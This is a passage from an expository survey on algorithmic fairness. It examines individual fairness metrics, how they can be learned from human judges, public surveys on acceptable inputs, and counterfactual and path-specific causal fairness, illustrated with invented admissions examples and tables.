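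If the metric uses raw scores, Nina and Paul are identical, and Nina and Otto are 10 marks apart. Using scores relative to the group average swaps these distances, so Nina and Otto are identical. As before, a gap of 20 marks counts as a distance of 1. The table shows the individually fair rule with the fewest dropouts under each metric, along with a plain lottery among all 2,000 applicants.

| | Raw-score metric | Relative-score metric | Lottery |
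|---|---|---|---|
| Nina's chance of a place (65, group 0) | 22% | 49% | 33% |
| Otto's chance (75, group 1) | 72% | 49% | 33% |
| Paul's chance (65, group 1) | 22% | 0% | 33% |
| Dropouts among the 659 admitted | about 33 | about 93 | about 330 |

The university cannot avoid choosing between the metrics by satisfying both. The raw-score metric requires the same chance for Nina and Paul, and the relative metric requires the same chance for Nina and Otto. Otto and Paul must then also have the same chance, even though they belong to the same group and Otto scored 10 marks more. The same reasoning applies at every score, so applicants with 55, 65, 75 and 85 must all have equal chances. If the university also refuses to give higher scorers a worse chance, its only option is the lottery, and half of the people it admits will drop out.

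Data can inform this choice, but someone still has to decide what a university place is for. An applicant from group 0 who scored 60 would drop out and one from group 1 who scored 70 would finish, yet the relative metric treats them as identical. If the purpose of a place is to produce a graduate, this favours raw scores. Someone who thinks places should go to the people who did best with the schooling they had would prefer the relative metric and accept more dropouts. Evidence that worse schools caused the 10-mark gap would strengthen that view, but it would not settle whether the university or the applicants from group 0 should bear the consequences of the worse schooling.

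### Moral judgments that come before the metric

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, makes a similar point with two imaginary universities. One trains its system on past decisions that favoured white applicants. The system learns this preference, and it predicts success accurately because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. The other university adds points to black applicants' scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, because the test may be biased and these applicants typically have less access to preparation. Its similarity metric might treat a black applicant who scored 1250 as close to a white applicant who scored 1400.

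Both systems use race, and each treats similar people similarly under some metric. Fleisher concludes that nothing in the idea of similarity distinguishes the two. Someone has to judge which use of race is fair before anyone can build the right metric, so individual fairness is circular as a definition of fairness. Philosophers have long made the same objection to the maxim that like cases should be treated alike.

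Fleisher considers the reply that a metric is still useful for collecting moral judgments. Once the university has decided how much a mark is worth in each group, it can use the Lipschitz condition to check every pair of applicants against that decision and find violations. Fleisher finds this promising but notes that it gives up the claim to define fairness. That seems a small loss for a regulator, who needs a workable rule more than a definition.

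Dwork and colleagues' demand that the metric be public offers a further reply. A university with a single cutoff at 70 has also chosen raw scores over relative ones, but it has never had to say so. If it published its metric, Paul could object to a relative one because his 65 counts for less than Nina's, and Nina could object to a raw-score one because it ignores her school. Publication gives both of them something specific to dispute, though it doesn't settle which judgment is right. This works best when the metric is simple. Few applicants could argue with a table of weights for several hundred inputs, or notice that a change of scale had halved their protection.

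### Similar treatment that is still unfair

Fleisher also argues that a system can treat similar people similarly and still be unfair to all of them. One example is a university that rejects everyone. In another, a system gives similar defendants similar risk scores, and then its creators raise every score by the same large amount for no reason. The differences between scores stay the same, so the Lipschitz condition still holds, but each defendant can object to being treated as more dangerous than before.

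A defender could say that these systems are bad or unjust without being unfair. Fleisher answers that fairness usually includes having a justification for how one treats people, and that a rejected applicant who called such a system unfair would not seem mistaken. Even if the defender is right about the word, a definition that permits such systems is less useful for making machine learning ethical.

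It is in a lender's interest not to refuse everyone, but a court may lose little by detaining too many people, so it has no comparable reason to keep risk scores down. The objection therefore succeeds against individual fairness as a complete standard. It does not refute the weaker claim, which Fleisher accepts, that a large, unexplained difference in how similar people are treated is evidence of unfairness.

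The principle that similar people should be treated similarly has exceptions. Fleisher cites Johnson and Jordan (2018), who point out that applying it strictly would forbid sharp limits such as a minimum driving age. Someone a day below the age limit is almost identical to someone a day above it, yet most people accept the limit because it is simple and predictable.

### Values that may not fit on one scale

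Fleisher's most technical objection is that for some decisions no accurate metric exists. In one example, a committee must choose between two applicants, Bridget and Claire, who have the same school grades and SAT scores of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions. The committee cares about both community and intellectual achievement, and can't decide. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320, which improves her application, but the committee may reasonably remain undecided.

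Now add an ideal applicant, Alice, and measure how far each of the others falls short of her. If indecision means that two applicants are equally far from Alice, then

d(Alice, Claire with 1300) = d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, Claire with 1320).

But Claire's improvement should bring her closer to Alice, so the last distance must also be smaller than the first, and no numbers satisfy both requirements.

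The argument depends on treating indecision as exact equality. Suppose instead that the committee can't perceive differences smaller than 0.015, and that the distance from Alice is 0.21 for Claire, 0.20 for Bridget, and 0.19 for the improved Claire. The committee can't distinguish Bridget from either version of Claire, but it can see that Claire has improved. An ordinary metric therefore reproduces the committee's behaviour.

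This reply fails if Claire makes a second noticeable improvement and the committee is still undecided. Anyone the committee can't separate from Bridget must lie within 0.015 of her on either side, and three versions of Claire that are at least 0.015 apart from one another can't all fit in that range. People comparing charity work with science prizes probably do stay undecided through several small improvements, so the objection still holds in cases like this one.

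It has less force in practice. A university that places Bridget and every version of Claire close together must give them nearly equal chances, which is roughly what an undecided committee would want. Deciding whether to place them close together is harder. If the metric puts volunteers and scientists far apart, the university may admit every applicant from one group and none from the other. Fleisher suggests replacing distances with a partial ranking that leaves some comparisons open, but concedes that such a ranking would constrain decisions less.

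### Asking a judge who resembles whom

If the metric depends on moral judgments, researchers can try to collect those judgments and calculate a metric from them. Fleisher's remaining objection is that people have biases they are unaware of, and a metric learned from their answers may inherit them. Asking more people reduces random error but not a bias they all share. Suppose each judge misjudges an applicant by about 10 marks at random, and all of them also undervalue group 0 by 3 marks. Averaging 100 judges reduces the random error to about 1 mark but leaves the 3-mark bias unchanged.

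Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, proposes consulting a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field and can recognise similarity without having to define it. The arbiter answers easy questions about whether person a is closer to b or to c, and hard questions about the numerical distance between two people. Few people are used to giving such numbers, so the method uses as few hard questions as possible.

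It starts by choosing one person, r, as a reference point. The easy questions sort everybody by distance from r. The arbiter then gives numbers for the first and last people in the sorted list. If the numbers are far apart, the method splits the list in half and repeats the step on each half; otherwise everyone in between gets the same number. The estimated distance between two people x and y is

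D_r(x, y) = |D(r, x) − D(r, y)|,

where D is the arbiter's true metric. By the triangle inequality this never exceeds the true distance. An estimate that is too small is safe, because a decision rule that respects the smaller distance also respects the larger one.

Sorting the university's 2,000 applicants takes roughly 20,000 easy questions, compared with two million possible pairs of applicants. At ten seconds each, these questions would still take one arbiter more than 50 hours. The number of hard questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of applicants.

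A single reference point can also lose a lot of information. If r scored 65, applicants with 55 and 75 are equally far from r, so the estimated distance between them is 0 and the university must treat them alike. A second reference point with a score of 40 recovers the 20-mark gap. Ilvento therefore uses several reference points and keeps the largest estimate for each pair.

Ilvento's main results assume that the arbiter has no explicit biases, answers consistently and never changes her mind, and that multiple arbiters always agree. A relaxed version lets the arbiter give slightly wrong numbers and call some comparisons too close to decide. Ilvento proves that the method works under these assumptions but does not test it on people.

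Fleisher knew of no research on learning metrics that explicitly considered implicit bias, but the longer 2019 version of Ilvento's paper suggests a partial remedy. The system could ask an arbiter whether race, for example, should affect a particular comparison. If the answer is no, other arbiters could make the same comparison with race hidden or changed. Different answers would show that race had influenced at least one arbiter. The check would probably miss a bias against something correlated with race, such as the name of a school.

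### Learning from ratings and from noisy answers

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, tried to learn a metric from people's judgments. They recruited Americans who said they had served on a jury and kept the answers of the 20 who passed their quality checks. Each participant rated 200 defendants on a five-point scale for how likely they were to reoffend within two years, and said whether each should get bail. The researchers assumed that these ratings reflect an underlying metric, so that defendants with similar ratings count as similar.

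Their algorithms fitted metrics to 140 of the defendants and tested them on the other 60. The learned metrics were only slightly better than straight-line distance at predicting a defendant's rating from those of the nearest defendants, but much better at predicting which of two defendants had a rating closer to a third's.

The participants were estimating risk and did not have to think about fairness. They earned ten cents for each bail decision that matched whether the defendant had reoffended and lost ten cents for each that did not. If a participant overestimated the risk of young men, for instance, that error would carry over into the metric. Participants also disagreed about whether to grant bail at the same level of risk. Of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, they granted bail to between none and 76.5 percent, depending on the participant.

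The 2026 method by Olson and colleagues returns to Ilvento's easy question but lets the judge make mistakes. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, in which

P(judge says i is closer to j than to k) = 1 / (1 + exp(d²(i, j) − d²(i, k))).

If j and k are equally far from i, the judge is equally likely to choose either. If the squared distance from i to k is 1 greater than the squared distance from i to j, the judge chooses j 73 percent of the time, and if it is 3 greater, 95 percent of the time. The judge makes more mistakes on hard comparisons than on easy ones, which is realistic.

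The method also assumes that d is a weighted distance built from a few combinations of a person's features. Ilvento gives a reason to expect a distance like this. Someone reading university applications can't compare every line of two files, and probably compares a few general impressions, such as talent and work ethic.

Olson and colleagues prove that the metric their algorithm learns approaches the true metric as the number of people in the data grows. In experiments, they made up metrics, simulated the judges' answers and checked whether the algorithm recovered the metrics. They then trained classifiers to be fair under the learned metrics. On five datasets, a measure of unfairness differed by at most 0.6 percent between the learned metric and the true one.

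The tests with artificial data used answers to half of all possible questions about 120 people, or about 840,000 answers. Real panels would answer far fewer questions. The model also assumes that one true metric underlies all the answers and treats every deviation from it as random. If all the judges undervalue group 0, the algorithm will learn the undervaluation as part of the true metric, and the classifier will look fair under both metrics.

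*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) notes that other methods use no metric and rely instead on a judge who can spot violations of individual fairness. Spotting violations is probably easier than describing similarity, but a judge who prefers raw scores will still report different violations from one who prefers relative scores.

### How far people agree

People agree only moderately about which individuals should be treated similarly. In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) showed ten people 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants, and asked whether a risk assessment system should treat the two defendants in each pair similarly. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.55 for one set of pairs and 0.51 for the other.

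Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) studied why people disagree about which inputs are acceptable in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. They surveyed 196 crowd workers and another 380 Americans who roughly matched the census. They asked whether it is fair to use each of ten kinds of information that the COMPAS questionnaire collects about defendants in bail decisions. At least 94 percent of the crowd workers accepted the defendant's current charges and own criminal history. Only 21 percent accepted education and behaviour at school, and opinion on personality was almost evenly split. More than half rejected five of the ten inputs, although none of the five is a protected attribute.

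Respondents also rated each input on eight properties, using a seven-point scale. The researchers then estimated how the odds of a person calling an input fair change with each extra point.

| The respondent's rating of the input | Effect of one extra point on the odds of "fair" |
|---|---|
| It is relevant to the decision | × 2.47 |
| It can cause the defendant to breach bail | × 1.29 |
| It can be assessed reliably | × 1.27 |
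| The defendant can change it by choice | × 1.18 |
| It is private | × 0.95 |
| Using it can cause a vicious cycle | × 0.84 |
| Using it can harm protected groups | × 0.95 (not significant) |
| Membership of a protected group can cause it | × 1.03 (not significant) |

An extra point for relevance would raise a person's chance of calling the input fair from 50 to 71 percent. The two properties most closely related to discrimination made no clear difference, at least in this scenario.

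A single formula based on the eight ratings correctly predicted, in 87 to 88 percent of cases, whether a respondent would call an input fair. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues infer that people weigh the properties in much the same way and disagree mainly about which inputs have them. Disagreement was greatest about causes, such as whether belonging to a protected group leads to having friends with criminal records. The researchers hope that better data could resolve some of these disputes. Disagreement about causes also matters for counterfactual fairness, which requires a causal graph showing which features the protected attribute affects.

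The hope may be too optimistic, because relevance, the most influential property, isn't purely factual. A person who thinks it wrong to hold friends' arrests against a defendant may call those arrests irrelevant for that reason, and evidence that they predict reoffending would not change the rating. The researchers found that asking about fairness barely changed how people rated the properties, but respondents can form a view on fairness without being asked.

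### Which demographic features should count

In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a similarity metric for defendants should include race, sex or age. They showed 234 participants pairs of real Maryland defendants with similar criminal records, one labelled low-risk and the other high-risk, and asked whether the difference in labels was fair. The study used 14 pairs. A control group saw only the criminal records, while the other groups also saw either race, sex or age.

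The researchers reasoned that if a metric is good, people should object when two defendants who are similar under it get opposite labels. If people were more willing to call the labels fair when shown the defendants' race, that would count against including race in the metric.

| What participants saw | Judgments of "fair" |
|---|---|
| Criminal record only | 54.0% |
| Criminal record and race | 55.9% |
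| Criminal record and sex | 54.2% |
| Criminal record and age | 58.5% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Few people gave written reasons, but those reasons were more informative. In 11 of the 13 explanations that mentioned race, people called the labels unfair and disregarded race. In 62 percent of the 66 that mentioned age, people used it to defend the different labels, often arguing that a younger person is more likely to reoffend.

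Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the metric should include age and sex but ignore race. The survey found no significant effect for any of the three, so they base this distinction on other arguments. US courts examine official distinctions by race most strictly, those by sex less strictly and those by age least strictly. The researchers also argue that age and sex are reasonable guides to the risk of violence, and that almost everyone would object if two defendants who differed only in race got opposite labels. If the metric included race, it might place those two defendants too far apart for their different labels to be flagged.

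Those arguments may be good, but they are the researchers' own moral and legal judgments, and their participants might not agree with all of them. When asked directly, only 17.5 percent of participants thought a model should use sex as an input, and 6 percent thought it should use race. A person can think sex is relevant to similarity and still unacceptable as an input, but a court that adopted both views would have to explain why.

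Over half of the control group's judgments accepted opposite labels for defendants with similar records, which is also a problem for individual fairness. Participants may have noticed differences in the records that the metric treated as minor, or they may have trusted the system's labels. The researchers also paid bonuses meant to bring answers into line with common sense, which could have hidden disagreement.

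### Majorities, experts and the people affected

Even a clear majority would be a doubtful basis for a standard meant to protect minorities. In the census-matched sample of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 12 percent of respondents were African American. If all of them had rejected an input and everyone else had accepted it, approval would still have been 88 percent. Similarly, Shah fitted a metric to the majority's answer for each pair, so if the same three of the ten judges had always dissented together, the metric would not have reflected their view.

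The argument for surveys is that someone has to decide which people are similar and which inputs are acceptable, and a developer who consults no one will decide alone. A survey can at least reveal an objection the developer had not considered. It works better as evidence of what people find unfair than as a vote that settles the matter, and using it as evidence requires reporting each group's answers separately.

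Shah asked 30 Black and 30 white respondents how large a gap in risk scores is acceptable between similar defendants. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median respondent would accept a gap of 0.039 half the time in the Black panel and 0.063 in the white panel. The samples were too small to establish a difference between the panels. Each panel also judged defendants of its own race, so even a clear difference could have been due to the defendants rather than the respondents.

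A limit on gaps in scores may also protect people less than they expect. In one of Shah's tests, a model exceeded the panels' limits for 22 percent of similar pairs. Moving every score 90 percent of the way to 0.5 removed all the violations that the test could detect, but changed no decisions at a cutoff of 0.5.

Expert panels would help most with factual disputes. A criminologist can say whether unstable housing makes people miss court dates, while many respondents could only guess. But experts have no comparable authority on whether Nina's 65 should count as much as Otto's 75. A regulator, unlike a university or lender, can settle that question for everyone at once and answer for the decision publicly. However, a regulator also responds to voters, so a minority may still need legal rights that don't depend on winning a majority.

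Giving affected groups a say would bring in people who know how a decision can harm them. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) reports a study of fairness judgments on COMPAS data but warns against basing policy on its results, because the participants had no stake in the system. It suggests asking prison inmates instead. Ilvento raises the possibility of letting historically disadvantaged groups choose some of the arbiters. But affected people have their own interests. Defendants would presumably prefer lenient scores, and future victims of crime, who are also affected, can't be identified in advance.

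To keep self-interest out of the choice of rules, John Rawls imagined people choosing them without knowing their own position in society. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (Cerbone, 2021) applies this idea to similarity metrics. The idea alone doesn't decide the university's case, because any rule that fills 659 places gives someone who doesn't know their group or score the same 33 percent chance. The choice then depends on how much that person worries about turning out to be in group 0.

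Somebody must also decide how to combine the panel members' views. Ilvento suggests learning a separate metric from each member, so that members can join or leave without the panel starting again, and then merging the metrics. Taking the smallest distance for each pair respects every member's judgment of who is similar, but it leads back to the lottery if one member uses raw scores and another uses relative scores. Taking the largest distance overrides both members, because it allows the university to treat Nina worse than Otto and Paul worse than Nina.

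Shah shows that satisfying everyone's view of who is similar can require large changes to scores, even when each view alone requires only small ones. Suppose four people have risk scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One community wants the first two scores to be within 1/6 of each other, and the last two as well. Another community wants the same for the middle two. Satisfying either community alone requires moving no score by more than 1/12, but satisfying both requires moving some scores by 1/4, because the limits together form a chain from the lowest score to the highest. With more people, the chain can be longer and the required changes larger.

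Ilvento recommends using the smallest distance only when arbiters disagree slightly. When they disagree strongly, Ilvento recommends that they discuss the particular people in dispute, hoping they will agree more easily about those people than about fairness in general.

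## What a causal model assumes about race, sex and discrimination

Counterfactual fairness depends on the judgments of whoever writes the causal model. That person decides which equations hold, which effects of race or sex are unfair, and whether race or sex can be a cause at all. The definition needs these judgments even though it never compares one applicant with another, and so seems to avoid the dispute over which applicants are similar.

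### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

The causal model of the invented university's test scores was X = 60 + 10A + U. It assumes that an applicant who scores 5 marks above the group 0 average would have scored 5 marks above the group 1 average had they been in group 1. Model 2 below drops that assumption. In both models, U follows the same bell curve, centred on zero.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
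|---|---|---|
| Score in group 0 | 60 + U | 60 + U |
| Score in group 1 | 70 + U | 70 − U |
| Applicant from group 0 with U = 5: actual score | 65 | 65 |
| The same applicant's score in group 1 | 75 | 65 |
| Decision in group 0, if the university admits everyone at least 4.4 marks above their group's average | Admitted | Admitted |
| Decision in group 1 under the same rule | Admitted | Rejected |

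Suppose U measures how much a pupil likes working alone. In Model 2, liking to work alone helps pupils in the schools that group 0 attends and holds them back by the same amount in the schools that group 1 attends.

Both models fit any set of test scores equally well. U is as likely to be 5 as −5, so 70 + U and 70 − U produce the same bell curve. Even an experiment that randomly assigned newborns to the two groups would not show which model is right. It would show the spread of scores in each group, but each child would grow up in only one group and have only one score. Checking a rule under many causal graphs, as some audits do, would not help either, because both models have the same graph, A → X ← U.

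The rule in the table is counterfactually fair in Model 1, but in Model 2 all 659 successful applicants would have been rejected had they belonged to the other group. A cutoff on U would be fair in Model 2, but it would admit applicants from group 1 who scored 65.6 or less and reject those who scored more. Most people would find Model 2 far-fetched, probably rightly, but the scores are not evidence against it.

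Less extreme alternatives are easier to believe. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) describes a family of models that differ in the correlation ρ between the score a person would get in one group and the score the same person would get in the other. Model 1 has ρ = 1 and Model 2 has ρ = −1. The university admits the applicant who scored 65. If ρ is 0.5, that applicant would have scored 72.5 on average in group 1, with a standard deviation of 8.7, and would have had only a 41 percent chance of reaching group 1's cutoff of 74.4.

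When Kusner, Silva and their colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness, they acknowledged in their paper that such assumptions are "in general unfalsifiable", even with experimental data on every variable. Silva also cites the statistician Philip Dawid, who calls some counterfactual assumptions metaphysical but accepts that they have uses.

A modeller can rule out some models with an assumption that most people would accept. Silva discusses an example from Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, who imagine law school applicants with a disability that halves the time they can study. Those who still apply are exceptional, so an average score among them is impressive. A model that uses only each applicant's distance from their group's average would treat an average scorer in this group like an average applicant without the disability. Silva adds the assumption to the model that nobody would have scored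 lower without the disability. An applicant with the disability then ranks at least as high as an applicant without it who has the same score.

A similar assumption is that nobody would score lower in group 1 than in group 0. This would rule out Model 2, in which everyone with U above 5 would score lower in group 1. It would still allow many models besides Model 1, and no experiment could test it directly.

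### Fairness under several models at once

In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) accept that experts will disagree about the causal model, so they look for predictions that are roughly fair under every candidate model. In their example, a university predicts which students will graduate on time. Race may affect whether a student needs a paid job, and a job leaves less time to study. Some experts might add an arrow from race directly to study time, or from having a job directly to graduation.

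Requiring exact fairness under every model soon rules out any useful predictor. At the invented university, Model 1 requires the same decision for applicants who are 5 marks above average in either group. Model 2 requires the same decision for someone 5 marks above average in group 0 and someone 5 marks below average in group 1. Together, they require the university to treat applicants 5 marks above and 5 marks below the average of the same group alike. If the university also refuses to favour lower scorers within a group, it has to hold a lottery. Russell and colleagues observe more generally that, as the number of models grows, the only predictor that is fair under all of them gives everyone the same prediction.

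They therefore allow a small difference. Let f be the predictor and x_{A←a′} the record that a person would have had with the value a′ of the protected attribute. For each model, they require that

|f(x_{A←a}, a) − f(x_{A←a′}, a′)| ≤ ε.

If a model gives several possible counterfactual records, the condition must hold with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The training procedure minimises

prediction error + λ × the sum over all models of the average of max(0, gap − ε),

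where the gap is the difference between the predictions for a person and their counterfactual. Russell and colleagues choose the smallest λ for which at least 95 percent of people meet the condition in every model.

With Models 1 and 2, this tolerance gives the university little extra freedom. Suppose ε is 0.1, and the university gives equal chances to applicants who are equally far above their own group's average and never favours a lower scorer within a group. The best applicant's chance of a place can then exceed the worst applicant's by at most 10 percentage points. Real candidate models usually disagree less than these two.

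Russell and colleagues tested the method on the COMPAS data with two causal models that differed in some of their arrows. Even at strict settings of δ, their classifiers were clearly more accurate than giving everyone the same prediction, and their accuracy approached that of an unconstrained classifier as ε increased. On the law school data, prediction error rose as they lowered ε.

Russell and colleagues advise against the alternative of giving each model a probability and averaging over them, because the averaged prediction could be very unfair to someone under one of the models, or even all of them, and a regulator may want to limit the worst case.

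The method still requires a list of models. An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that the method does not address the harder problem of having no such list. Experts can include only models they have thought of and consider credible.

### How much error a fair predictor can withstand

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, start from a single model and examine how much unmeasured confounding could matter. Unmeasured confounding occurs when something missing from the model influences two of its variables. In their model of the law school data, race affects college grades and entrance exam scores, and grades also affect exam scores. The model assumes that everything else affecting grades is unrelated to everything else affecting exam scores, but private tutoring, for instance,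 could improve both.

Their test has four steps.

1. Fit the model without confounding and train a predictor on each student's error terms, the parts of the grades and exam score that the model does not explain.
2. Fit a second model in which the two error terms have a chosen correlation p.
3. Use the second model to calculate the grades and score that each student would have had with a different race.
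4. Run the predictor on the real and counterfactual records, and average the squared difference between its predictions.

Researchers generally cannot determine the true value of p from the data. They can instead increase p until the predictor becomes unacceptably unfair, then ask experts whether that much confounding is plausible. Statisticians have reasoned this way since Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer.

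On the law school data, unfairness jumped as soon as p moved away from zero, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slight misfit in the model caused the jump and that numerical problems caused the final rise. They found a similar pattern in a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, where they predicted health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation. When three pairs of error terms could be correlated, they used an optimisation method to search for the most damaging combination of correlations.

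In both datasets, the fair predictor's unfairness stayed below that of ordinary predictors, whether or not those used race as an input. This comparison is loose, because Kilbertus and colleagues measured the ordinary predictors' unfairness as the distance between their predictions and the fair predictor's.

The analysis also could not reveal the difference between Models 1 and 2, because in every model it covers, a person's error terms would stay the same in another group, and in Model 2 they would not. Later work on causal sensitivity analysis includes *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024).

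### When sex affects the choice of department

People who agree on every equation in a causal model can still disagree about which effects of sex are unfair. The standard example is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. As Hu and Kohler-Hausmann recount in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), the university accepted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments. Women had applied more often to departments with more applicants per place.

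Suppose that a graduate school has two departments. Engineering admits 60 percent of its applicants and literature admits 20 percent, and neither considers an applicant's sex. Of 1,000 men, 750 apply to engineering, and of 1,000 women, 250 do. The school therefore admits 50 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women. The causal graph is

sex → department → admission.

The counterfactual also depends on how people choose a department. Assume that a quarter of applicants would choose engineering whatever their sex, a quarter would choose literature whatever their sex, and the remaining half would choose engineering as men and literature as women. Of the women who applied to literature, two-thirds would then have applied to engineering had they been men. As a man, such an applicant would have had a chance of admission of

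2/3 × 60 + 1/3 × 20 = 47 percent,

compared with 20 percent as a woman. The school is counterfactually unfair to her.

Path-specific fairness forbids the influence of sex only along causal paths that somebody has judged unfair. Write D(a) for the department that a person would choose if their sex were a, and R(a, d) for their chance of admission to department d if their sex were a. Counterfactual fairness in its original form requires

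R(a, D(a)) = R(a′, D(a′)).

If the path through the choice of department is acceptable, the requirement becomes

R(a, D(a)) = R(a′, D(a)).

The woman's sex changes, but she still applies to literature. Her chance of admission is 20 percent either way, so the school is now fair to her. If literature instead admitted 25 percent of men and 20 percent of women, the school would be unfair to her under both requirements.

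The question of which paths to allow also arises in Russell and colleagues' graduation example. A believer in strict meritocracy might say that the hours a student studied should keep their actual value in the counterfactual. Someone else could reply that a student with a paid job did not freely choose to study less.

Silva explains how to allow one path and block another when they meet at the same variable. Suppose an interviewer's rating depends on the department an applicant chose and, unfairly, on the applicant's sex. A woman rated 61 would have been rated 65 as a man applying to the same department. The predictor may use her department and both ratings, because the pair would still be 61 and 65 if she were a man. It may not use her actual rating alone. Calculating the other rating again requires an equation for the ratings, and Silva warns that path-specific fairness is hard to put into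 practice.

### Resolving variables and proxy variables

Judging every path separately is tedious in a large graph. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) suggests labelling variables instead. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A proxy variable, such as a name, is one that the protected attribute influences and that people think should not affect the decision. This definition is narrower than the usual meaning of proxy.

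The labels can be used in two tests. The sceptical test rules out every path from sex to the decision unless it passes through a resolving variable. The benevolent test allows every path unless it passes through a proxy variable. Both tests apply to the graduate school, where sex affects admission only through the choice of department.

| Label given to the choice of department | Sceptical test | Benevolent test |
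|---|---|---|
| Resolving variable | Passes | Passes |
| No label | Fails | Passes |
| Proxy variable | Fails | Fails |

The school's admissions and the equations are the same in every row. In *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), Kilbertus describes this labelling as a matter of "deliberate judgment calls".

There are reasonable arguments for each label. An admissions office does not control what applicants want to study, and it would be odd to accuse it of discrimination because more women prefer literature. But the school decides how many places each department has, and it could have given literature more. If teachers had discouraged girls from taking mathematics, treating their later choice of department as free would also leave them to bear the effects of that discouragement. The same disagreement applies to the invented university, where a single cutoff at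 70 is fair if the test score is a resolving variable but fails the sceptical test if the score has no label.

Proxy variables have a practical advantage, because an experimenter can change a name but not an applicant's sex. Kilbertus and colleagues require that

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)),

where R is the decision or score and P is the proxy variable. Setting the name to p or p′ for everyone must not change the overall distribution of R.

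Suppose a referee gives an application 3 more points if it carries a man's name. Let P be 1 for a man's name and 0 for a woman's, and let X be the referee's rating. A score that uses X alone fails the test, because X includes the 3 points. A score that uses X − 3P passes, because subtracting 3P removes the effect of the name. This score keeps any other influence that sex has on the rating, such as through the applicant's choice of courses, and the benevolent test permits this.

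The correction requires the effect of the name itself, which sending referees the same application under different names would measure. Subtracting the average difference in ratings between men and women would be wrong, because that difference includes other influences.

Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that the joint statistics of the data cannot in general show whether a predictor passes the sceptical test, even when everyone agrees on which variables are resolving. Their proof uses the two situations that Hardt and colleagues had already shown to be statistically identical. With the same variable labelled as resolving in both, the most accurate predictor passes the test in one and fails it in the other. Under some additional assumptions about the graph, the data can show whether a predictor passes.

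Measuring only the direct effect of sex brings back the problem of confounding. If women need more determination than men to apply to engineering, those who do apply may be stronger candidates on average. Equal admission rates within the department would then hide discrimination against them. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal models, drew a larger graph of the Berkeley case that includes aptitude as an unrecorded variable.

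Researchers can check how much confounding might affect a finding of discrimination. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) reports a test under a rule that forbids any direct effect of sex on the outcome. The lower bound on the estimated harm stayed at or above 0.172 at every strength of confounding tested. This supports the finding of discrimination as long as the real confounding is no stronger than the levels tested.

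### Whether sex is separate from its effects

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the path-specific calculations are wrong to treat sex and the choice of department as separate. They dispute modularity, the assumption that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that one could alter without changing the others. Without modularity, one could not change an applicant's sex, hold the department fixed and call the result the direct effect of sex.

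They explain the objection with religion. Attending Mass and believing that the Pope is infallible are part of what Catholicism is, but a causal graph might show them as effects of being Catholic. Modularity would then imply that if every Catholic went to synagogue on Saturday instead of Mass on Sunday, being Catholic would keep the same meaning and the same other effects. They compare replacing Mass in this way to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves something that is no longer water.

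On their account, the social category of sex also consists partly of what the graph shows as its effects. People associate mathematics with men and encourage boys more than girls to pursue it, and more men apply to study it. These patterns are part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. Changing them would change the category, so sex might no longer affect admissions in the same way.

Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The decision is irrational and perhaps cruel, but it lacks what makes sex discrimination distinctive, because attached earlobes have no wider social meaning. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, the same rejection would start to resemble sex discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that the direct effect of sex is a special kind of wrong only because of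 the social patterns that the causal graph puts on other paths. Separating the direct effect from those paths therefore discards the information needed to judge it.

They do not claim that every decision influenced by sex is wrong, and they accept that deciding which ones are wrong requires a moral theory. They propose replacing causal graphs with diagrams of the social facts that make up a category, so that people can debate which uses of that category are unfair. They do not explain how an admissions office could turn such a diagram into a decision rule.

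The objection is more convincing for some counterfactuals than for others. It is hard to say how a school would treat women if as many women as men applied to engineering, because a society in which that happened might differ in many other ways. But one woman's decision to apply to engineering does not change what it means to be a woman. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that one can imagine such changes for individuals, but reply that researchers use these cases to make general claims about how sex affects outcomes. An applicant who wants to know whether she would have got in as a man may not need a general claim.

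### Which counterfactual is meant

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, imagine Nora, a Latina applicant who was denied admission, and a claim that she would have been admitted if she had not been Latina. Evaluating this claim requires saying what race is and what else about Nora would have been different.

The invented university shows how much the second choice can matter. Suppose worse schools account for 6 marks of the 10-mark gap between the groups, and lower family income accounts for the other 4. The university admits everyone who scores 70 or more, and an applicant from group 0 scored 65.

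| What would have been different | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Only the group that staff believe the applicant belongs to | 65 | Rejected |
| That belief and family income | 69 | Rejected |
| That belief and the school attended | 71 | Admitted |
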